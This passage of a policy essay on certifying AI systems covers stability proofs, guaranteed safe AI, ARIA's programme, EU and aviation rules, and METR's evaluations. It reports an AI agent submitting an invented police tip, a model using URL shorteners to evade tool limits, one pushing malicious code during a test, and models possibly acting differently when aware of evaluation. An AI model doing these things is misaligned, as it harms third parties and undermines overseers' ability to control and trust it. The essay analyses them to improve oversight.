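An engineer then notices the bias and adjusts the model so that g is zero, which raises V from 0 to 400. A monitor that charts V raises an alarm about drift, and the control program starts to undo the correction. The gap grows back to 2 points after one month, 3.8 after two and more than 10 after seven. The system is behaving as certified, so the bank can keep the correction only by changing the reference state, which voids the certificate.

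### Stability around a safe set

Defenders of certification can reply that stability is only one of several requirements, just as a stable aircraft also needs strong wings and working brakes. Defenders can also replace the reference state with a safe set, which contains all the states that someone has judged acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers already prove that controllers keep robots and drones inside a safe region.

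For the bank, the safe set might be every gap between −2 and 2 points, with V as the distance from g to the set. The control program now fails the test, because when g starts at zero, it reaches 2 after one month and 3.8 after two, so V rises from 0 to 1.8. The bank gets no certificate until it changes the program.

This is a good reply, but it moves much of the difficulty from the proof to choosing the safe set. Suppose that 60% of applicants from group A would repay and only 40% from group B. A perfect model would approve exactly those who would repay, so the groups' approval rates would differ by 20 points and the model would fall outside the safe set. It would pass if the rule compared only applicants who would repay, because it approves all of them in both groups. Mathematics cannot settle which rule is fairer. The second rule is also hard to monitor, since a bank never learns whether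 the people it rejected would have repaid.

Asymptotic stability allows a system to leave the safe set as long as it returns. That may be fine for a pendulum, but if a model wrongly refuses a family a loan and they lose their house, returning to the safe set doesn't undo the harm. When harm is irreversible, the proof must show that a system that starts in the safe set stays there at every step.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

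On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which was about a killing and had a form for tips. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form with the name and contact fields blank. A spam filter caught the tip, so it never reached investigators, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

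Using a model does not change its weights, so this was a single harmful act by an unchanged model. The table applies the criteria from earlier sections to the incident.

| Criterion | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Weights stay near their validated values | No movement |
| Outputs match those of the validated version on the same inputs | No difference, because it was the same model |
| Inputs resemble those in the operating domain | No drift, because the domain was random webpages |
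| System returns to its accepted state after a disturbance | A full return, because the next task starts afresh |
| CUSUM of harmful acts stays below its limit | One act, too few for an alarm |
| Agent never submits a form to an outside website | A violation, which a filter could have blocked |

The first four criteria would have missed the tip because the damage was in the police department's records and didn't affect the model's own state. CUSUM adds up evidence over time, so it is unsuited to detecting a single act. With a normal level of zero, an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, one harmful act would raise the sum only to 0.5. Any alarm would also have come after the model sent the tip.

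The last criterion would have worked. It defines a safe set of actions, and an ordinary program between the agent and the internet could enforce it, like the program that caps an agent's payments. But someone has to think of the rule first. Brinsa reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting a form.

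A ban on all forms would also block searches, because a search box is a form. If the agent may search but may not send tips to the police, the filter has to distinguish between the two, which brings back the problem of specification. The filter must also withstand workarounds. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching webpages.

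A statistical test might have revealed the risk in advance. If the model does something like this in one task in 1,000, a tester who ran 3,000 tasks would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but would still have to recognise it as a failure.

Brinsa concludes that approval should cover a documented combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls. Giving an agent access to a new database would then reopen the approval even if the weights stayed the same. The incident supports this view, since a list of permitted actions, unlike a bound on the model's drift, could have prevented the harm.

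### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposals would require a proof of safety before an AI system acts. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) start from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. Under this scheme, a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Even a superintelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem, so people could safely accept verified code from an AI they do not trust.

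Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea from programs to physical actions with "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks a formal rule before it allows an action. A secure chip in a drone, for example, could keep the motors off until it had checked that the planned flight met the rules. Graphics processors would not run programs without proofs, and DNA synthesisers would not make sequences without them. A terrorist who used AI to design and spread a virus would have to get past all these checks.

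Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful programs in use would not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. AI would discover useful algorithms, then rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example. An automated tool analyzed a neural network that had learned to add and produced Python code that did the same. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Addition has a short, exact definition, but nobody has one for giving good medical advice.

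Dalrymple and colleagues allow the AI to remain a neural network. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a reliable upper bound on the probability that it does not.

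Unlike most neural-network verification, which relates a network's inputs to its outputs, this approach uses a world model. The text of the false tip could have been harmless in a crime novel, so to block it, a verifier would need a world model in which text entered into that form reaches murder investigators, and a specification that forbids invented testimony.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance, partly because a system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. This difficulty arose in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to push malicious code into a real open-source project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Brinsa reports that when researchers replayed the situation, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, and newer models did so in between 0% and 13%. Anthropic and the institute had the same transcript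 but disagreed about how the newer models would behave in real use. Anthropic doubted that awareness of the test explained the improvement, while the institute thought it might, because the newer models mentioned being evaluated far more often.

Progress has been fastest on the verifier. Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), an essay with the same title as Tegmark's talk, reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs within about two years. AI has since passed that level and greatly reduced the work needed to prove things about software. But better theorem proving does not supply an accurate world model or the right specification, and most objections concern those two parts.

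### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics object that mathematical proofs are about symbols, while AI causes harm in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers formally verified the design of a computer that helped guide the landing. Their proof covered every permitted input to the design but not the parachute, the Martian wind or a faulty transistor, so nobody had proved that the rover would land safely.

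Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that checks DNA sequences and allows their synthesis only if the risk of harmful use is provably below a set limit. For a new sequence, the verifier would need a model of what the sequence does in a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such a guarantee would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". AI may make that progress much faster, but someone would still have to measure what happens inside cells.

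Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about 10⁻⁵. To confirm that error rate with 99% confidence, testers would need about 460,000 independent checks without an error. The formula is sound, but using it requires the extensive sampling that the proof was supposed to avoid.

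Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that a system is safe for every action in a set that people might take. This can make the system very cautious. Suppose a self-driving car takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If any pedestrian might step out 2 metres ahead, the car must stay below about 10.5 kilometres per hour to guarantee stopping in time. Human drivers go faster because they assume that most people will stay on the pavement. An engineer could put the same assumption into the world model, but the safety guarantee would not hold when someone stepped out.

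Another of their replies is that an AI capable of carrying out a complicated, dangerous plan must understand the world well, so adequate world models must be possible. This does not follow, because finding one harmful plan that works takes less knowledge than ruling out all of them. A poisoner needs to know about only one poison, but proving that a new molecule is harmless requires knowing all of its effects on the body.

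Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can dispute a written assumption about how pedestrians behave much more easily than one hidden in a network's training data.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to define harm. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so a rule that a chatbot may share only authentic images would not prevent misinformation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is vague, and that measurable substitutes tend to fail once a system optimises for them. If a company defined harmful advice as advice that leads to complaints, a chatbot could meet the specification by telling people what they want to hear. Cryptographers have similarly proved schemes secure,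 then found that their definition of security left out a way to attack them.

Advocates reply that almost every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of what the system should do. That is true, but developers can correct a poor training target after they see the results, while the formal statement behind a guarantee has to be right beforehand.

A more practical reply is to start with narrower properties. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Such a proof would be valuable, although someone with a stolen password could still get in. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could specify these pathogens as a list of sequences, which is far easier than defining every harmful use of DNA, but the list would not include new pathogens.

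Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system when its parts are hard to specify. It is difficult to write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car does not hit anyone" is a usable specification for the car. The world model then has to include the camera's mistakes.

### Is the system in use the one in the proof?

A buyer can check the proof for a DNA synthesiser and still not know whether the machine matches it. The manufacturer might have used a different chip or left a backdoor. The problem is worse for a chatbot on a company's servers, which users cannot inspect. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

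Tegmark and Omohundro would build systems from small components that each have their own proof, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe sensors that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them. This would make it much harder to swap or alter a machine. But a genuine sensor that no one has tampered with can still give misleading data. If someone holds a lighter under a thermometer, it sends a correctly signed reading that is wrong about the room. The system's proof would then be true of the reading but not of the room, just as a proof about a neural controller can fail on the real machine.

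### Omohundro's case for provable contracts

*Regulating AGI* (Omohundro, 2025) argues that the law cannot rely on liability to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most tasks. Liability law makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, which requires finding out who was responsible, but AGI could get past security systems, hide its origin and act strategically. Omohundro would therefore use provable contracts to prevent harmful actions. AGI would also make such contracts practical, because people could use its skill at proving theorems to build trustworthy constraints.

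This is a strong argument for enforcing rules in advance, especially against catastrophes whose damage nobody could pay for. The objections about modelling and specification still apply, because a provable contract enforces only the rule that someone wrote. In the police case, a contract that listed the same prohibitions as the agent's instructions would not clearly have required the hardware to block the form.

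Hatfield-Dodds accepts that formally verified software is worth building but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. If developers built verified tools instead of generally capable AI, their products would be uncompetitive. Tegmark's answer in the talk is to ban AGI by law unless it has quantitative safety bounds, just as the United States bans the sale of drugs without them.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

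The largest test of these ideas was supposed to come from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years, with Dalrymple as director. Advanced AI would help build a "gatekeeper" that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to keep other AI agents within agreed limits. Possible uses included running clinical trials and balancing Britain's electricity grid, which had cost £7 billion in 2022/23. Dalrymple hoped for the kind of assurance people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

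In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the main machine-learning phase, in which a dedicated team would have developed the specialised AI. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives Dalrymple's reasons. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and general-purpose models would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would have been selected. ARIA put the money towards a broader set of open-source tools for writing and checking proofs.

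ARIA later also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. It had originally planned to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

The programme revised its plan in May 2026. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and, eventually, verified control systems. The £18 million intended for machine learning went to the tools, and ARIA has since given eight cybersecurity projects £22 million. The projects include work on containing AI agents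 and on protecting code in millions of Android devices.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning phase before choosing a team. ARIA says it did so because general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected and governments and companies seemed unlikely to agree on gatekeepers in time. Since nobody built and tested the full system, the cancellation is not evidence that gatekeepers are technically impossible. The programme has not shown that they are feasible either, because it has not demonstrated an AI that runs a power grid under a mathematical guarantee.

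The move to cybersecurity fits the critics' argument that proofs work best on software, where the world model can be nearly exact. But ARIA also chose it because cyberattacks are an urgent threat and results come faster than in physical industries. An earlier programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, had shown that verified components, including the seL4 kernel, could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter.

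Ammann's plan still includes energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, and lists Lyapunov and barrier functions among the certificates its tools should handle. Ammann also accepts much of what the critics say about specifications. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. Ammann treats two further problems as unsolved: how to make those specifications legitimate to the people they affect, and how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in question. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

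## What would it take to make such a certificate a legal requirement?

Several of the main rules for AI in Europe and the United States contain provisions that a stability certificate would need, such as a rule for updates or a right to inspect a model's weights, but none sets a numerical limit on how far a system may drift. To make the certificate compulsory, a legislator would have to combine these provisions and add such a limit.

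### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that screens job applicants, scores people for credit or acts as a safety component in a product such as a lift. Article 9 requires the company that puts the system on the market, called the provider, to manage the system's risks throughout its life and to test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance over the system's lifetime. A provider could use a Lyapunov bound or a tested failure rate to meet these requirements. But the provider also chooses the threshold, which only has to suit the system's purpose.

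Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to guard against feedback loops in which biased outputs become later inputs. This is close to the worry about models that influence one another, but the duty is to reduce the risk "as far as possible", so an inspector would have no figure to compare with a measured coupling strength.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment showing that it meets the requirements. For most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment and credit, the provider does this itself. An independent organisation, called a notified body, takes part only for some biometric systems and for products that already needed one, such as many medical devices. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented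 at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a company that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations.

The missing numbers could come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows such a standard, the law presumes that it complies with the matching requirements. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management inside companies that provide AI, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

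Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the rules. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, whose providers have separate duties under the Act. It instead points companies to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

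A stability threshold could enter EU law through a harmonised standard on robustness, without new legislation. The standards bodies took 41 months to publish a management standard, so a standard with an agreed threshold would probably take years.

### Neural networks in aircraft

Aviation regulators have the strictest certification practices and have gone furthest in adapting them to AI. Under the DO-178C standard, engineers measure how much of the software their tests have exercised. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test gives 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input involves all of its neurons to some degree. This makes the measure useless for neural networks, so regulators need another one.

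The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decided to write its standards before approving products. EASA presents its first proposal, published in November 2025, as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to the comments by September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

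In the meantime, EASA has told early applicants that it expects quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than it did in testing. The statistical margin for certified boxes of weights is a bound of this kind. EASA does not fix the size of the bound, which depends on the application. If the applicant changes the hardware or software that runs the network, the earlier approval does not carry over automatically, and an impact analysis is needed to determine which parts of the assessment to repeat.

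According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA was at first willing to accept only networks that had finished learning before installation, and none at software levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. In June 2026, EASA extended its guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to advanced automation.

The FAA began with a product instead. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, proposed a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. It is a level D function, the lowest level with any objectives, and the pilot can ignore the suggestion. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough and recorded it in an issue paper, the document the FAA uses to settle a new question for one project. The FAA also plans to start with models that do not change after installation.

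Both authorities are waiting for a joint standard on machine learning, which EUROCAE will publish in Europe as ED-324 and SAE International will publish in the United States as ARP6983. The two bodies set up their committee in 2019. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE has since moved its target for ED-324 to 31 December 2026 and its target for a supporting document to June 2027. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government research report from June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

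### Medical devices and bank models

The most developed legal rule for updates comes from medicine. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the tests that each new version must pass, and the risks. It can then release any version that follows the plan without filing a new application.

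Suppose the plan for software that finds strokes on brain scans allows monthly retraining, as long as the new version detects at least 92% of the strokes in a locked test set and raises no more false alarms than the version the FDA authorised. The manufacturer can release a version that meets both conditions to hospitals at once, but not one that detects only 91%. If the manufacturer wants the software to read children's scans, which the plan does not mention, it has to apply again.

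This plan is already a certificate with a reference version, a permitted range and a rule for expiry. The manufacturer supplies the numbers, which apply to only one device, but FDA reviewers can reject them. The plan could also include a certified box of weights, though the tests on patients' scans would matter more.

US bank regulators took a different approach in their 2011 guidance on models. It called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who were independent of a model's developers and had enough influence to get it changed. Banks were to review every model at least once a year and validate material changes. The guidance set no limit on error or drift, and left bank examiners to judge whether a bank's process was good enough.

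| Regime | Numerical criterion | Who checks | What triggers a new check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Chosen by the provider | Usually the provider; sometimes a notified body | Substantial modification, unless planned at the first assessment |
| EASA, early applicants | A generalisation bound, with no general figure | EASA | A change to the model or its platform |
| FDA change plan | Proposed by the manufacturer for each device | FDA | A significant change outside the plan |
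| US bank guidance of 2011 | None | The bank's own validators, then examiners | Material change; at least a yearly review |

### Certifying the firm or the product

A company can already get an AI certificate, but it usually covers the company's management. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and corrects mistakes. An auditor can award the certificate without testing any model. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one, a year and a half before Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police. The certificate did not cover what the model might do on a particular website, so the false tip did not contradict it.

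Other schemes examine the product. CertAInty, which Zurich University of Applied Sciences developed with the Swiss certification company CertX, links its requirements to technical tests of the trained system, such as whether it stays reliable when inputs are noisy. The IEEE Standards Association's IEEE CertifAIEd assesses AI systems against ethical criteria. Only the product tests resemble an airworthiness check, but these schemes are voluntary, so a company that expects to fail can choose not to apply.

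### A number that would survive an appeal

A compulsory scheme would give companies a strong reason to dispute results, so someone would have to be responsible for the threshold. Levy and Perl assign that job to an authority. An authority without accident records like those behind the FAA's 10⁻⁹ figure could start from human performance where it has been measured. For instance, if clerks wrongly refuse 2% of valid benefit claims, an AI system that handles the same claims should do at least as well. This wouldn't work for tasks that people have never done, such as supervising thousands of agents at once.

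The reference state would be harder to settle than the number. If a benefits agency validated a chatbot in January and parliament changed the rules in April, a chatbot that stayed close to its January answers would give wrong advice, yet keep its certificate because its answers had not changed. The law would have to state who can change the reference state, on what evidence, and how soon they must do so when circumstances change. It would also have to stop a company from changing the reference state merely because its model had drifted.

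Even the outcome of a proof can depend on the machine used, because rounding can make a counterexample work on one machine and fail on another. A legal standard would therefore have to name the hardware and software for the decisive test. Otherwise, the losing side would raise the discrepancy, and courts would have to choose between two results that were both obtained honestly.

### What METR was allowed to see

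A certifier also needs evidence, and the amount depends on the claim. A certifier can bound a failure rate using a model's outputs, but needs access to the weights to establish a bound on them. A claim about an agent's behaviour requires logs and usually evidence from outside the agent's own records. The AI Act lets a notified body inspect a trained model and its parameters if other methods have proved insufficient, but most high-risk systems never go to a notified body, so this right will rarely matter.

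For frontier models, evaluators' access has depended on agreements with the companies. METR, a non-profit that tests such models, has had some of the best access. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude models, METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further non-public evidence on request. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could state that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

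*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) rested on much less, since it used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but made no redactions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had correctly judged the risk from its models to be low, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An official certifier who received only the applicant's own report could hardly have gone further.

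METR's next assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, so METR saw far more than it had before, but the public saw less of the evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

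In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, and that neither 1.3 nor 3 times would be a surprise. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot repeat the analysis.

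A companion review shows why details matter near a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97.

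Certification is possible even when the evidence is confidential. Aircraft manufacturers also keep their designs secret, and passengers rely on the FAA to review them. But the FAA is a public authority that can demand documents and refuse approval, and Congress can question its officials. METR has no such powers and depends on the company's continued cooperation. A legal scheme would have to give the certifier a right to the evidence and let someone other than the applicant decide what to redact.

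### The 737 MAX and the supply of certifiers

The FAA's powers did not prevent the most damaging certification failure of recent decades. The agency has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so US law allows it to delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf but stay on the company's payroll.

With the Boeing 737 MAX, information got lost between the company and the regulator. Boeing's original safety analysis assumed that the new flight-control software could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA engineers who had relied on the original figure learned of the change only after the first crash. If the aircraft had held a stability certificate, the change would have invalidated the evidence behind it,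 but nobody who could reopen the case knew about the change.

Boeing also assumed in its safety case that pilots would respond to a software fault within about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Four of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about this but did not tell the agency. The two crashes killed 346 people. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over who is selected to represent it and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with these employees' work.

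Delegation can work, since flying became very safe during decades in which the FAA delegated. It becomes dangerous when the certifier's employer loses money if certification is refused and the regulator knows too little to notice bad decisions. Both conditions are common in AI. Self-assessment under the AI Act goes further than delegation did at Boeing, because the regulator doesn't appoint anyone inside the company.

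The alternative is independent certifiers, but there are few. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from a UK government that has since left office, counted over 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market. Together they contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, or less than £2 million each on average. Only third-party firms could act as independent certifiers, and they made up a relatively small part of the market and faced numerous barriers. The department hoped the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035.

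METR's work at Anthropic suggests how much labour certification would involve. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one expert's time, and focused mainly on a single question about a single company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should not hold equity in the company they assess. People who understand frontier models well enough often work for the companies that build them, so a certification law would probably need a budget for training and paying its own experts.

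### Updates, monitoring and suspension

Slow assessments are a problem for systems that change quickly. METR reviewed Anthropic's models as of 15 July and published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. If a developer changes its model every two weeks and each certificate takes eleven weeks, five newer versions will need certificates by the time the first version gets one.

An approved change plan, like the FDA's, is the best existing way to handle updates. The certifier examines the range of permitted changes once, and the developer checks each new version against it. The plan has to require the developer to compare every version with the one that the authority approved, so that small declines cannot add up unnoticed. Because the developer would be running the checks, inspectors would need to repeat some of them without warning. Otherwise the developer would be checking its own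 product with too little oversight, as Boeing was.

Monitoring can catch problems that the plan missed, but someone has to report them. The Philadelphia police, for example, did not learn of the July tip until October. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and to report serious incidents to the authorities. For a stability certificate, the provider would also need to report alarms, such as a CUSUM total above its limit, before an incident occurs.

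An alarm achieves little unless someone can take the system out of use. Under the AI Act, national authorities will be able to order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a high-risk system, and to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the main duties. A company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, but nobody can recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Suspension can also be dangerous. Airlines flew other aircraft when regulators grounded the 737 MAX, but an electricity grid that relied on a suspended AI controller would need a conventional backup ready to take over, as runtime assurance already provides.

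The United States has shown that a government can block frontier models without any stability standard. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that the arrangement is licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

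The American arrangement therefore includes early access to models and the power to suspend, both of which advocates of certification want, but it has no published criterion. Without one, a developer cannot know in advance what would make a model acceptable, and outsiders cannot judge whether a withdrawal was justified or a release was safe. The EU, by contrast, has detailed public duties, but they do not yet apply to most high-risk systems.

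### Cost and incumbents

Certification is affordable for many products, but a few claims are prohibitively expensive to certify. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The upper figure is about 4% of annual revenue for a company that earns €1 million, and 0.004% for one that earns €1 billion. The estimate covers compliance with the current AI Act, which has no numerical criterion.

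A strict threshold would widen the difference between large developers and start-ups. If one trial costs a cent, ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 takes 4,600 failure-free trials and costs $46. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion takes 4.6 billion and costs $46 million, which only a large developer could afford. Large developers may therefore welcome a strict standard, especially if their engineers help to write it.

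Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly bought time. Other commentators stress the relief the amendments brought. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, for example, notes that they simplified the obligations of smaller organisations. Simpler paperwork for small companies is reasonable, but a lower safety threshold would not be, because a braking system that misses pedestrians is equally dangerous whoever made it. To help small companies compete under a strict criterion, a regulator could pay for shared test facilities or publish verified components that anyone may use.

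Lawmakers would have to weigh the effort of certification against the harm it prevents. For a narrow controller the comparison is favourable, since verifying the laser-guided drone took less than an hour of computing. For a general-purpose model the comparison can't be made, because nobody has a certificate that would rule out the worst harms.

### Gaming a published number

Once developers need a certain test result to sell a product, they will aim for that result, and the simplest trick is to take the test repeatedly. Suppose a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 1% chance of passing. A company that submits 50 slightly different versions of such a model, each tested on fresh samples, has about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The certifier can counter this by registering every attempt and dividing the 1% among them. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 trials and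 50 attempts are allowed, each version would need about 8,500 trials without a failure instead of 4,600. This correction less than doubles the number of trials per version, but it works only if companies cannot run the test privately beforehand.

A fixed set of questions is easier to cheat on, because the developer can train on it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is already hard to tell whether companies' training has merely taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Keeping the questions secret would help, but it would also prevent outsiders from repeating the test, which is a main attraction of Levy and Perl's proposal. It would be better to publish the program that generates the questions and draw new ones for each test. A developer could still train for the distribution of questions the program generates, which does little harm if that distribution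 matches real use but a lot if it leaves out the cases that matter.

Developers can also redefine what they measure, for example by choosing a state variable that barely moves or a narrow operating domain that their customers will ignore. The best protection is a certifier who understands the product and has the authority to reject the specification itself, which again depends on the supply of experts.

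### Is a premature standard worse than none?

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that people are talking about verification before the science can support it. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine its operators. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions. Cotra still expects that reducing the risk durably will require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally.

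Adopting a standard too early could do harm. Customers might trust a certified product with work outside its operating domain. Engineers might stop looking for better measures once one was written into law. A weak rule can also replace a stronger one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges that Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

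The history of the 10⁻⁹ limit, however, supports using an approximate limit. The figure started as a rough estimate, but it became useful because manufacturers had to organise their evidence around it, investigators examined every crash, and authorities revised their rules. An approximate limit for AI could become useful in the same way if the law required reports of failures and set a date for revising the limit.

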